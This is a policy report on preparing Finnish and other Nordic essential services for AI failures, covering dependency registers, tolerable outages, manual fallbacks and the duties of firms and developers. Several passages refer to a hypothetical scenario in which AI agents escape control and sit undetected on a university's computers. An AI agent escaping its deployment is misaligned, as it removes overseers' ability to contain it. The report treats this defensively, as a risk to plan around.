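Finland's vital functions are too broad to plan for directly, since one of them covers both card payments and drinking water. The Finnish Government therefore divides them into strategic tasks and describes each task's purpose, how it is done and who takes part. Task 28, for example, is to keep the financial system working. The Ministry of Finance is in charge, and the Bank of Finland, the supervisory authorities and the banks do most of the practical work. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment is in charge of Task 31, energy supply, but energy companies carry out the measures.

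Even a single task is too large for one fallback plan, so the ministry has to divide it into services that a customer would miss, such as paying by card in a shop or receiving wages. A service is probably small enough if someone can count how much of it is delivered each hour or day and say who would first notice a drop. Card payments, measured by approvals per hour, meet this test, but the financial system as a whole does not.

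Finland is also naming the organisations behind these services. Its law on critical entities came into force on 1 July 2025 and covers sectors such as energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure, according to Fimea's *Resilience of critical entities*. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Critical Infrastructure Protection and Crisis Resilience Act*, the ministries' lists of these entities were due in July 2026, and each listed entity must assess its risks, write a resilience plan, take measures to stay resilient and report incidents that could disrupt its service. The EU directive behind the law allows nine months for the first risk assessment, so many entities will be working on theirs until spring 2027. Ministries should ask them now to include AI in these assessments, while they are already examining their dependencies.

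After this round, ministries will designate critical entities only every four years. The government must also approve a national plan for their resilience at least every four years, according to the law on Finlex, Finland's legal database. That is slow for AI, since staff can come to rely on a tool within a year of its first trial. The law also doesn't treat AI as a separate sector. A hospital may have legal duties while the foreign developer of the model it depends on has none.

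Researchers at VTT, a Finnish research centre, and the Hanken School of Economics have questioned whether a fixed list can capture what is critical. In their study for the Prime Minister's Office, they argue that this depends on what people need, how urgently they need it, how scarce the means of meeting that need are, and whether people can get access to the service (Hanken School of Economics' *Study*). This helps explain how an AI tool can become critical without anyone deciding that it should. If a benefits agency lets go of the staff who used to read applications, the tool becomes more critical because the alternative to it is now scarce, even though the tool has not changed.

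### Estonia's shorter list

Finland's strategy assigns 56 tasks but does not rank them by how soon harm would begin. Raieste and colleagues propose a stricter choice in their doctrine for Estonia, published in June 2026. The doctrine is not law. Two of its ten authors have some commercial interest in the outcome because they work for Nortal, a company that builds government IT systems.

They argue that AI has made attacks so cheap that a state which defends everything equally will defend nothing well. It should instead make sure that no attack is decisive, so that an incident does not become a crisis. They propose six policies:

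- Choose the few functions that must not fail, and rehearse a fallback for each.
- Protect the digital services that everyone else relies on for trust, such as identity and signatures.
- Set minimum security standards, and enforce them through independent audits and public purchasing.
- Give defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, with courts reviewing their actions afterwards.
- Plan the country's cyber workforce as a whole, including reservists and volunteers.
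- Tell the public about serious incidents within 24 hours.

The first policy would create a Minimum Viable State. A function would belong in it only if its loss would, within minutes or hours, directly endanger lives, public order, payments between banks, the state's constitutional functioning and authority, or trust across the whole country. Political importance alone would not qualify a service. The policy would cap the list, set it in law, and divide everything else into two lower tiers.

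| Tier | Examples | How long it can be down |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population registers, grid and water control, hospital and emergency-line systems, core payment systems | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Wider health care, taxes and benefits, transport, large banks beyond settlement | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, municipal back offices, consumer digital services | Best effort, with limits |

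Raieste and colleagues put a function in the top tier only when it has no acceptable degraded mode, yet they require a rehearsed fallback for every function in that tier, which is confusing. They probably mean that the fallback must deliver nearly the full service. For example, a tax office could process only a third of its returns for a week, but it would be unacceptable for an emergency line to answer only a third of its calls.

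For each top-tier function, the state must also decide who supplies it. It can run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to audit the supplier and end the contract. The paper applies these options to frontier AI and argues that the systems a state builds around a model are the strategic asset, rather than the model itself. That is sensible as long as the state can replace the model. Instructions and checks written for one model may work badly with another, so the agency needs to test the replacement in advance.

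The second policy covers what Raieste and colleagues call the National Trust Backbone, which has six layers: digital identity, legally valid signatures, official registers, secure data exchange, audit and redress, and protected hosting. If officials can check who signed an instruction and whether a record has changed, a forged order or a software agent that has escaped control can do less damage. Raieste and colleagues would give each agent credentials for one job at a time and revoke them when the job is done.

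Concentrating trust in a few services also makes them attractive targets, so the backbone has to work when part of it fails. In 2017 Estonia found a flaw in the chip on its identity cards and suspended the certificates on about 750,000 of them as a precaution. The country kept working because people had another way to prove who they were. The paper concludes that a state needs several means of identification built on different technology, and that people should use the alternatives routinely. It also recommends keeping registers separate, signing each entry where it is made, and storing a second copy of the most important registers in another cloud or a friendly country.

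Their targets for switching to a backup in the backbone are measured in days, but the table allows national identities to be down only for minutes. Both can be met only if people routinely use the alternatives. People who already have a second means of identification can switch at once, while the state takes days to move everyone else.

Their boldest proposal is to let a cyber regulator force a service into its fallback, by suspending a top-tier system or ordering a switch to a tested alternative, much as an aviation regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. The power would be set out in law, limited in time and subject to quick review by a court. It would be useful in an AI failure, because an organisation may hesitate to turn off a model that still seems to work.

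The proposal would need two changes for that purpose. Raieste and colleagues would allow the order only for serious non-compliance, but a model can develop a dangerous fault while its owner complies with every rule. The law should therefore allow an order when a service is unsafe, even if no one has broken a rule. A regulator also needs proof that the fallback works before issuing an order, or the order could cause an outage.

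### Tracing what each service depends on

Once planners have a list of services, they trace each one's dependence on AI, cloud computing, power, telecommunications and staff. For every dependency, they record the supplier, its location, and what would stop if the dependency were lost for an hour, a day or a month. Raieste and colleagues recommend such a register for each top-tier function, with the fallback listed alongside. They also want software to update the state's map of its digital systems automatically, because a map drawn by hand soon goes out of date.

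Dependence on AI is harder to trace than dependence on electricity because the AI can be several suppliers away. A hospital may buy a model directly, use record-keeping software that contains one, or send samples to a laboratory whose own supplier uses one. The hospital can find a model it bought directly in its invoices. It has to ask its suppliers about the others, and may need a contract clause to get an answer.

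In spring 2026, Traficom surveyed 54 organisations that matter to security of supply and found that 90% used AI (*Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla*, 2026). Among the users, 29% used it in work critical to their core business, and 47% of respondents planned such uses (Traficom's *Liite*, 2026). If those plans go ahead, AI will soon be part of many more critical services. Only 41% had worked out how an attacker might target their AI systems, and 35% were not sure that their organisation had introduced AI safely.

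Traficom describes the results as indicative. Only 54 organisations responded, so 29% of the AI users is about 14 organisations, and the published figures do not show which sectors these belong to. The survey supports the claim that critical use is growing, but a ministry cannot use it to work out how much its own hospitals or power companies depend on AI.

About a fifth of the respondents used autonomous systems such as AI agents. These systems need more detailed entries in the register, because an agent can act in other systems as well as give advice. Suomi.fi's *Cybersecurity of artificial intelligence agents* (2026) describes guidance that risk rises with the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach and the importance of the decisions it may make. The register should therefore list every system an agent can access and the person who can withdraw that access.

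The VTT and Hanken study, published on 27 August 2026, examines the same problem across the whole of society, looking 20 years ahead. The August warning that risk management is lagging behind Finland's dependence on AI comes from this study. According to Jarmala, experts at the project's workshops saw a growing weakness in keeping critical data on foreign servers and relying on single cloud providers. Their examples included official registers and patient records. The researchers also warn that AI companies can change their prices at short notice, so public buyers should examine a supplier's business model as well as its current price. A sudden price rise could leave a hospital without its AI service, just as a supplier's failure would.

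The study draws on expert judgement and foresight methods as well as other research, so its conclusions are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. Other Finnish organisations hold similar views. Sitra's *Mistä kasvua tekoälyn aikakaudella* (2026) describes the EU as dependent in practice on the largest American cloud companies because it lacks large-scale AI infrastructure of its own. *ICT-alan uhkakartta* (2025), from the industry association Teknologiateollisuus, lists dependence on large suppliers among the threats to the ICT sector.

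Dependencies can also be circular. The Finnish Government notes that electricity and communications networks rely heavily on each other. A power company may need a mobile network to send out repair crews, while the mobile network needs power to stay on. If both also use cloud services, whose data centres need power, planners have to decide in advance which of the three restarts first and what it will run on until the others return.

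Tracing dependencies can also show that backups share a weakness. Suppose a hospital has three independent systems for sorting referrals, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given week. The chance that all three fail in the same week is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose all three use the same model, which has a 0.5% chance each week of a flaw that disables them all. The chance of losing all three rises to about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times higher.

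Buying a fourth system based on the same model would barely change that figure. Replacing one of the three with trained staff who do not use the model would cut it to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, even if the staff also had a 1% chance of being unavailable. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of a shared flaw, so the calculation cannot predict real failures. But it shows why a hospital should ask which model each product uses before it pays for another backup.

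### Setting a tolerable outage

Planners should base the longest tolerable outage on the harm people would suffer, not on how fast the IT department expects to repair the system. They ask when the first serious harm would occur and work back from there. The answer can depend on the date, so the plan should use the worst one. A benefits agency, for example, might manage without its payment system for a week just after payday, but for only a few hours the day before.

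The VTT and Hanken researchers recommend that Finland adopt something similar, which they call time-based resilience thresholds. A ministry can check a threshold stated in hours. If a hospital can tolerate four hours without its records but needs six to set up paper forms, it has a two-hour gap to close.

Each function also needs a limit on how long it can tolerate wrong answers from AI. A hospital could wait a day for software to sort its non-urgent referrals, but if the software sorted them wrongly for a day, a patient with cancer might not get a call. The limit runs from the first wrong decision, so it includes the time needed to notice the fault. If staff take four days to see the pattern, as in the shared malfunction scenario, even a fallback that starts in ten minutes is too late. Having people regularly check a small sample of decisions without the model would shorten the delay.

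The fallback then has to start within the tolerable outage, handle enough of the work to prevent serious harm, and last as long as the failure might. Staff may be able to work double shifts for a weekend, but not for three months, which is Sweden's endurance goal.

A service usually has several possible fallbacks. Switching to another AI model is often quickest, but that model may share the first one's faults, and other suppliers could run short of capacity if all the failed model's customers moved to them at once. Older software with fixed rules is more independent of the failed model and still fairly fast. Manual work is slower, but it can continue when the cause of the failure is unknown. An organisation can also simplify the service, for example by postponing routine cases. A critical service should have at least one fallback that uses no AI, because people responding to a loss of control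 over an AI model may have to turn off every tool built on it.

### Payments, power, health care, emergency calls and benefits

Banks use machine-learning models to flag payments that look fraudulent. The systems that move money between banks can run without these models, so losing a model is less serious than losing the payment network. But without a model, a bank has to choose between letting more fraud through and holding up legitimate payments. A faulty model may instead block legitimate payments, as in the shared malfunction scenario. A sensible fallback is a set of simple rules that staff can switch on within minutes, such as a lower limit on payments to new recipients.

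An AI-enabled attack could stop payments. The Finnish Government says financial services depend completely on telecommunications, IT systems and electricity. The Bank of Finland and the Financial Stability Authority maintain a backup system for daily payments during serious disruptions. The state uses two banks for its own payments and has an agreement with an emergency bank. Finland's strategy calls for critical services to continue on national resources if the country loses access to international ones, though it acknowledges that European institutions hold many of the powers involved.

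Electricity companies use AI mainly to forecast demand and wind power and to plan maintenance, while conventional automation generally controls the grid. Losing a forecast would not cause a blackout, but operators would have to keep more generating capacity ready in case their estimates were wrong. This will matter more as weather-dependent production grows, since the VTT and Hanken researchers expect volatile supply to be Finland's main energy problem. Operators can fall back on older statistical forecasts if someone keeps them running and compares them with the AI forecasts.

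The greater danger to the power supply is an attack on the control systems, which the Finnish Government describes as automated and open to cyber threats. Grid companies can reroute power, and when supply falls short they can cut off areas in turn for short periods. If they lose remote control altogether, crews have to operate substations by hand. The number of qualified people who can reach the substations then limits how much of the network stays on, and a plan should state that number for a winter night.

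Health care uses AI in more varied ways. Doctors use it to write notes and to help read scans, and hospitals can use it to sort referrals. A sudden outage would mostly slow work, since doctors can still examine patients and write their own notes. An attack that takes down patient records would do more harm, because staff would lose information about allergies and medicines. To keep working through such an attack, a hospital needs paper forms and a recent copy of essential records that staff can read without the network.

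The fallback also has to reduce the amount of work. In a serious disruption, the Finnish Government plans to put urgent care first and move staff and other resources between regions. If the disruption affects two or more of the wellbeing services counties, which run Finnish health care, the ministry can put one of them in charge. This arrangement suits a cyberattack on a few hospitals better than a shared malfunction, which could hit every county at once.

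Emergency calls have the shortest tolerable outage, but the AI involved may be the easiest to do without. Dispatchers in Copenhagen have used software that listens to calls and alerts them to signs of cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial that *JAMA Network Open* published in 2021. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, and those without them recognised 90.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Trained dispatchers were a good fallback for that tool, but they may not be for newer systems that take over more of the call.

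An emergency centre cannot do without the phone line, the caller's location and the link to ambulances. Finland's centres use a common information system, so if one centre is overloaded, another can take its calls, but a fault in the system could affect all of them. The fallback is paper call cards, maps, radio contact with ambulances, and enough people to answer calls. Attackers might also use AI voices to flood the lines with false calls. The centres would need a way to filter these out without hanging up on someone who sounds strange because they are ill.

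Benefits agencies can use AI to answer questions, read attachments and sort applications. Since 2023 Finnish law has allowed automated decisions by authorities only under rules people wrote in advance, which keeps machine learning out of the final decision. An AI failure would therefore slow applications more than it would change who gets paid, except where staff follow a faulty AI summary. For IT failures, the Finnish Government lists backup systems for paying benefits, service points across the country, and payments to people who cannot access their own money. Applications may also rise sharply in a crisis, while the agency is working more slowly.

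The agency could also repeat last month's payment to everyone already receiving a benefit and correct the amounts later. It would overpay some people, but no current recipient would go without food while waiting for a calculation. This would not help new applicants, so the remaining staff should deal with them first. A government decree can change the amount and payment of benefits in emergency conditions, but an AI outage may not legally qualify as an emergency. The agency should therefore find out beforehand whether ordinary law would allow it to repeat payments.

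### How a short outage becomes a long backlog

A fallback that handles only part of the work creates a backlog. A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 applications a day and normally processes them all with AI. If the AI fails and staff can process only 3,000 a day by hand, the backlog grows by 7,000 a day and reaches 35,000 after a five-day outage.

Suppose the agency can process 12,000 applications a day by working overtime once the AI returns. It still receives 10,000 new ones every day, so the queue shrinks by only 2,000 a day. At that rate, clearing the backlog of 35,000 takes 17.5 days. The disruption therefore lasts 22.5 days in all, although the AI was down for only five.

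Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity after the outage. If staff could process 11,000 applications a day, recovery would take 35 days, and at 10,000 the queue would never shrink. Demand matters just as much. If the crisis also raised applications by a tenth, to 11,000 a day throughout the outage and recovery, the queue would reach 40,000 and take 40 days to clear at 12,000 a day, more than twice as long as without the rise.

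The order in which staff process applications also affects who suffers. If they process them strictly in the order received, the longest wait in the original example is 3.5 days. If they take new applications first because those are easier to find, someone who applied on the first day could wait more than three weeks. Most agencies will want to take urgent cases first and the rest in the order received, and they should write that rule down before an outage.

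The agency can also calculate the longest outage it can tolerate from the longest queue it can accept. If it can accept a queue of at most 20,000, and the queue grows by 7,000 a day, it can tolerate an outage of a little under three days. For it to tolerate five days, staff would have to process at least 6,000 applications a day by hand, twice what they can do now. The ministry can then decide whether to pay for more staff, simplify the applications or accept a longer queue.

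### How manual fallbacks decay

The figure of 3,000 applications a day will not stay true by itself. Staff who learned the work before AI will leave, and new staff may never learn it. Experienced staff who use AI every day may also lose some skill. Forms, passwords and instructions go out of date.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

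The study was observational, so it cannot prove that AI caused the drop. The centres also carried out more examinations in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Planners also cannot infer from bowel examinations how fast a benefits officer or grid operator would lose skill. Still, the finding is a good reason to measure performance without AI instead of assuming that experienced staff will cope.

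Few organisations will have learned this from experience. None of the organisations in Traficom's survey had adopted AI and later given it up, so their staff may never have had to return to the old way of working for long. In the agency example, if manual capacity fell from 3,000 to 2,000 applications a day, a five-day outage would leave a queue of 40,000 and recovery would take 20 days. The plan would still list 3,000 a day, so nobody reading it would know that capacity had fallen.

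Raieste and colleagues want every top-tier fallback run on a published schedule, with the results sent to the regulator, because "untested fallback is not a fallback; it is a hope." Regular practice probably maintains skills better than one large annual test. An agency could process a small share of its cases without AI every week to keep staff in practice and measure its current manual capacity. It would also have a sample of human decisions to help it catch a faulty model. This would slow work every week, and managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to drop the practice.

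Real failures will provide better evidence than practice, if someone studies them. From 1 January 2027, Finland's Safety Investigation Authority, which already investigates transport accidents, will also be able to investigate very serious cyber incidents. Its investigators can examine how a failure spread and how organisations responded (Teige 2026, *Finland Opens Cyber Failures to Scrutiny*). They could compare how long an outage an organisation had planned to tolerate, and how much work it had expected to do manually, with what happened. The new powers may not cover AI faults that weren't caused by a cyber incident, so ministries would have to arrange their own investigation if such a fault affected several organisations.

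## Giving firms their duties

A ministry can set a two-hour limit on card payment outages, but only banks and their suppliers can meet it. A preparedness plan therefore needs a way to bind private firms. The Nordic countries use a mix of law, contracts and goodwill, which works best on firms with staff, assets and a reputation in the country. A frontier AI developer may have customers there but none of these.

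### Finland's supply agency and its pools

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had 103 staff in September 2025 and worked with a network of about 1,500 companies and communities (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2025). It is too small to plan for each of them, so it relies on the National Emergency Supply Organisation, in which industries do much of their own planning. The organisation has broad sectors, such as energy and food supply, and about thirty pools for particular industries, according to EK's *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*.

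A pool brings together firms, authorities and associations from one industry. Businesses manage it, and it decides which firms in the industry are critical to security of supply, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Public–private partnership*. The construction pool is typical. Rakennusteollisuus RT, the industry's association, says the pool tracks the resources available for building, proposes ways to secure scarce materials, helps firms with continuity plans and organises exercises.

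Joining costs a firm little. The fuel and gas pools charge no fees, and their courses are free, according to the Chemical Industry Federation's *Security of supply*. Industry associations usually host the pools, and the federation hosts these two. The supply agency pays a pool's secretary, who works in the association's offices, close to the firms.

The National Emergency Supply Council advises on the whole system. By law, its chair and at least half of its other members must come from business. Topi Manner, chief executive of the telecoms company Elisa, will chair it until March 2029, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New Security of Supply Act enters into force* (2026). The council analyses threats and proposes yearly priorities for the pools, but it cannot give firms orders.

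For years a single Digital Pool covered digital services. The pool's annual report, Digipooli's *Toimintakertomus 2024* (2025), describes its main task as improving digital security in the business operations most critical to security of supply. In November 2025 the board of the National Emergency Supply Agency decided to replace the pool with a full sector. According to the agency's *Security of supply of digital society strengthened* (2025), the Digital Pool's companies and some newcomers would form four new pools, and the existing Media Pool would join them. Hartikainen's *Digitaalisen yhteiskunnan resilienssi on huoltovarmuuden selkäranka* (2026) names the four as telecommunications, digital infrastructure, software and cybersecurity.

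None of these pools is named for AI, but an AI failure could concern any of them. A cloud outage would fall to the digital infrastructure pool, an AI-enabled attack to the cybersecurity pool, and a faulty model inside hospital software to the software pool. The sector should decide beforehand which pool takes the lead in each case. *ICT-Alan uhkakartta 2025* (Nyqvist, 2025) lists threats identified in the Digital Pool's workshops, including dependence on large suppliers, American influence, uncertainty about alliances and compliance with the EU AI Act.

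### What is voluntary and what is law

Finland's new Security of Supply Act came into force on 1 April 2026 and turned the supply agency from a public body into a government agency. Firms can still choose whether to join a pool, but according to the Finnish parliament's record of the act, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 177/2025 vp* (2025), they must give the agency any information it needs for certain tasks, including monitoring critical industries and protecting critical infrastructure. They must provide it free of charge and without undue delay, even if it is confidential, though journalists' sources are exempt. If a firm refuses, the agency can set a conditional fine, which the firm has to pay only if it keeps refusing.

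This could help hospitals find out which models their suppliers use, which they cannot easily do alone. The agency could ask the main vendors of health care software which AI models their products contain and who hosts them. It could then see whether several hospitals depend on the same model, and the act lets it share its overall picture of the situation with the pools.

The act gives the agency no general power to make a firm buy a backup system or train staff for manual work. Those duties have to come from other laws, such as the one on critical entities or Finland's Cybersecurity Act, which has applied since April 2025 and covers 18 sectors. According to Mondaq, the Cybersecurity Act requires firms to manage their cyber risks, including in their supply chains, and to report significant incidents.

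Contracts fill part of the gap between legal duties and voluntary cooperation. Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 22/2025 vp* (2025), a committee report on the bill, notes that the bill adds rules on production and capability reservations. In these contracts, a firm agrees in normal times to make or provide something that the agency can call on only in a serious disruption or an emergency. The agency can also subsidise preparedness from a special fund, but it must show that the market would not provide the measure, that the money changes what the firm does and that the support ends after a set time.

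Firms have not welcomed every part of the reform. In its comments on the draft, the industry confederation EK (2025) described Finnish cooperation as a mixture of statute, contract and, most importantly, voluntary commitment. It feared that a government agency would be slower and more bureaucratic, and would treat critical firms as objects of policy instead of partners. The draft gave business no seats on the agency's steering group. EK asked for four, and the final act provides for two, as expert members. It is too early to judge whether firms will become less willing to cooperate, but the dispute suggests that a government that adds legal duties when planning for AI failures may get less of the help that firms now offer freely.

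### Swedish agreements and Norwegian councils

During the Cold War, Sweden made peacetime agreements with individual firms it would need in war, settling what each firm would keep producing and which employees would stay at work instead of being called up for military service. Sweden let this system lapse along with the rest of its total defence, and a 2019 government inquiry, *Näringslivets roll inom totalförsvaret*, examined how to involve business again. A 1982 act obliges businesses to take part in total defence planning and provide information when an authority asks.

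A Finnish pool gets an industry to plan together, while a Swedish agreement commits one company to a particular delivery. AI planning needs both, because a pool can work out how hospitals would cope without a model but cannot guarantee that the model's supplier will send an engineer. The Swedish practice of settling who will stay at work is also useful for AI, since few people can repair a complex AI system and several customers may depend on the same people.

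The Norwegian Government's *Norwegian civil society equipped to deal with crisis and war* describes involving firms more closely through seats on preparedness councils and stricter legal requirements. Councils already existed in areas including health, power supply and transport, and the government aimed to have one in every critical area by 2026. At a higher level, the National Total Defence Forum brings together the armed forces and the heads of about 30 state agencies, but businesses attend only when invited.

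Norway also has a much older duty called industrial safety. Most large and medium-sized industrial companies must have their own people and equipment to deal with fires, injuries and chemical leaks until the emergency services arrive. Each company assesses its risks, then organises and trains its team to deal with them. The Norwegian Industrial Safety Organisation can also order other companies to set up a team if their risks or location make it necessary.

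The same idea would suit firms that run AI agents in essential services. A national cyber centre may need hours to send help, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Governments could require each firm to have someone on every shift who knows how to cut off an agent's access and start the fallback. It would also be useful if governments could extend these duties to more firms case by case, since a small software company may become as important as a large one.

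Norway uses contracts to secure specific supplies. In summer 2024 the government made an agreement with four grain businesses to help build up a national emergency stockpile. It plans more such agreements in civil sectors, and long-term agreements between firms and the armed forces.

### Why firms take part, and where the system falls short

Some firms take part because the law requires it, and others because they get a contract or a subsidy. Self-interest is often enough, though. The Norwegian Government points out that disruptions can bankrupt a company, so many precautions pay for themselves. EK considers information the most important resource for a firm's preparations, particularly analysis of what is happening and how it might develop. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* says that surveys of the Finnish network in 2024 and 2025 found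 strong commitment to voluntary preparedness, and that some members wanted more exercises.

These incentives are weaker for a frontier developer. A Nordic contract is a small part of its income, and the developer knows more about its own models than any supply agency. But it may not know who depends on them, because many customers reach a model through another company's software. A supply agency could offer it a list of the essential services that would stop if a model failed, in return for early warnings. The list would help the developer avoid withdrawing a model on the day a country pays its pensions.

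Voluntary cooperation has not been enough to prepare even Finnish firms. The supply agency interviewed a record 140 of the critical companies that the system exists to prepare, and found their cyber capabilities at the same level as in 2022, although cybercrime had increased. The survey cannot show how these companies would have done without the pools, but it suggests that courses and exercises alone will not get firms ready for AI-enabled attacks.

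Another weakness, evident in Sweden's lapsed agreements, is that contracts protect a country only while the state keeps renewing them. Firms can also be unsure whom to contact. EK complained that Finland's law on critical entities divided the national contact point's tasks among several bodies. Both EK and the supply agency had wanted the agency to be the contact point. A foreign developer with an urgent warning would find such an arrangement even harder to follow than a Finnish power company would.

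### What an AI preparedness plan would ask of firms

Organisations that use AI in essential services are the easiest to regulate, because most of them are in the country and many already have legal duties. They should tell their ministry which models they depend on, keep a fallback ready, report AI faults and have staff who can stop an AI system at any hour. They should also write the relevant duties into their contracts with suppliers. Otherwise a hospital may be responsible for a fault that only its software vendor can correct.

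Cloud and data-centre operators control the computers on which models run. In an outage, they should tell authorities which services are down and when each is likely to return, and restart essential services first. If AI agents escape, operators may be the only ones who can find the copies, isolate the machines running them and preserve the evidence. Operators and authorities need to agree beforehand on who can request this and how to verify a request, because attackers could otherwise use a forged one to shut down a hospital's systems.

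Frontier developers can do things nobody else can, such as restore an earlier version of a closed model or explain what a new version does differently. A plan would need five commitments from them, some of which cloud operators should make too.

The first duty is to give customers notice before withdrawing or changing a model. A customer needs notice at least as long as the time it takes to switch, minus the time it can manage on its fallback. If a benefits agency needs 60 days to test a replacement and can work manually for 14, it needs at least 46 days' notice. Anthropic has promised in its customer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which would be enough for that agency. But such promises cover planned retirements, not withdrawals forced by a dangerous fault or a government order. When a firm changes a model, critical users should be able to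 stay on the old version until they have tested the new one.

Priority access means that when a developer can serve only some of its customers, emergency services and hospitals come before advertising firms. Someone has to rank customers in advance, since most will describe their own work as urgent. The ranking could follow the tolerable outages that ministries have set. Priority access is least dependable in the long version of the loss-of-service scenario, because a contract with a Finnish hospital would not override an order from the developer's own government.

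A developer should send a short alert within hours of an incident, even if it knows only that something is wrong, and a full report later. Alerts should cover agents that reach outside a test as well as faults in products. If this rule had applied in the loss-of-control scenario, the Nordic university would not have waited nine days to learn that the agents were on its computers.

Developers also need a contact on duty at all hours who can take actions such as suspending an account or restoring an old model, or quickly reach someone who can. The national cyber centre needs a similar contact for developers to call, and both sides should test the numbers before a crisis.

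Help with recovery matters most after a shared malfunction. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and uses a faulty model for five days. Without more information, staff have to recheck all 50,000 decisions. If the developer can describe the fault precisely enough to narrow it to 4% of cases, staff can concentrate on 2,000. This works only if the agency has kept its own records, because the developer may have deleted the data or, for privacy reasons, never had access to it. Nordic governments have also paid too little attention to recovery. *Nordic Resilience* (Wigell, Hägglund and colleagues, 2022) concluded from interviews that Nordic cooperation did not address the recovery phase.

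### What laws and pledges already require

The recent American laws deal mainly with safety and transparency, not with keeping a service running. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes three of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

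A developer that reported an escape after nine days would meet California's deadline but miss New York's. In either case, the report goes to an American state, which has no obligation to notify the Finnish government. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that causes injury or death, so a long outage would not normally qualify.

The EU AI Act gives Nordic governments more to work with. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Its definition includes disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", which would exclude most outages. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to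 the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

Cloud operators already face stricter deadlines than developers. The NIS2 Directive, which Finland's Cybersecurity Act implements, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But a cloud company usually reports to the EU country where it has its main establishment. If that is Ireland, Finnish authorities may get the warning only indirectly.

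Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration, on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The declaration promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate" (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). It sets no deadlines. The alerts could be very useful to a Nordic cyber centre, but only if the signatories agree on who receives them and how soon.

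| What a plan needs | Nearest existing duty or promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawing or changing a model | California requires a public report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model | Time to prepare, and any notice of withdrawal |
| Priority access in a crisis | None in these AI laws or the Paris Call | A ranked list of users and a duty to follow it |
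| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, "without undue delay" in the EU, shared alerts under the Paris Call | Reports of outages, and direct alerts to the countries affected |
| A contact on duty at all hours | The EU AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU | Someone available at night who can change or suspend a model |
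| Help with recovery | EU incident reports must cover possible corrective measures | Technical help for users, and compensation |

Incident reporting is the only one of the five with firm legal deadlines. A country that relied on AI legislation alone would therefore know more about a failure afterwards but have few rights to assistance during it.

### Measuring what companies contribute

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to judge companies on more than legal compliance. It covers companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models. It adapts an earlier framework for assessing how well countries could withstand AI risks, and uses it to assess how a single company strengthens or weakens a society's ability to do so.

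The framework has 16 indicators in four groups. Four indicators cover vulnerability, such as how widely a company spreads its agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Four cover coping with a failure, for example by stopping an agent, logging its actions or repairing the harm. Six cover adaptation, including incident disclosure and outside testing. The last two cover lasting improvements to society's defences, such as security tools that other organisations can use. Most of the indicators come from an expert list of high-priority measures for managing the risks of AI agents.

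Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft because the company publishes an unusual amount about its AI governance. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches, and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator. They considered whether each excerpt described a firm commitment or only an aspiration, and whether Microsoft kept the responsibility or passed it to customers.

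Microsoft's documents were strongest on agents' identities, capability testing and defensive security tools, where resilience also helps to sell its products. They were weaker on matters that could cost the company money or limit its freedom, such as fixed limits on what it will deploy, emergency shutdown, disclosure of incidents and remedies for people harmed. Error repair had 15 matches, among the most of any indicator, but "remediation" usually meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating anyone. A simple count of mentions would have made Microsoft look better than the closer reading did.

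The results describe what Microsoft says in public, not what it does. The company may have made other commitments in private contracts, and its published commitments may not work in practice. Simons and colleagues also studied only one company and did not test whether different people would code the same excerpts in the same way. They present Microsoft as an illustration and do not score it.

The framework has a more basic gap for crisis planning, because none of its 16 indicators covers whether a company gives notice before withdrawing a service, ranks customers in a shortage or answers the phone at night. It was designed for agents that do harm, so a company could do well on every indicator and still leave its customers unprepared for an outage. A supply agency could add questions on these points and put them to suppliers directly. In Finland, it could use its legal right to information,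 where that applies, to learn what public documents leave out.

### When the supplier is foreign

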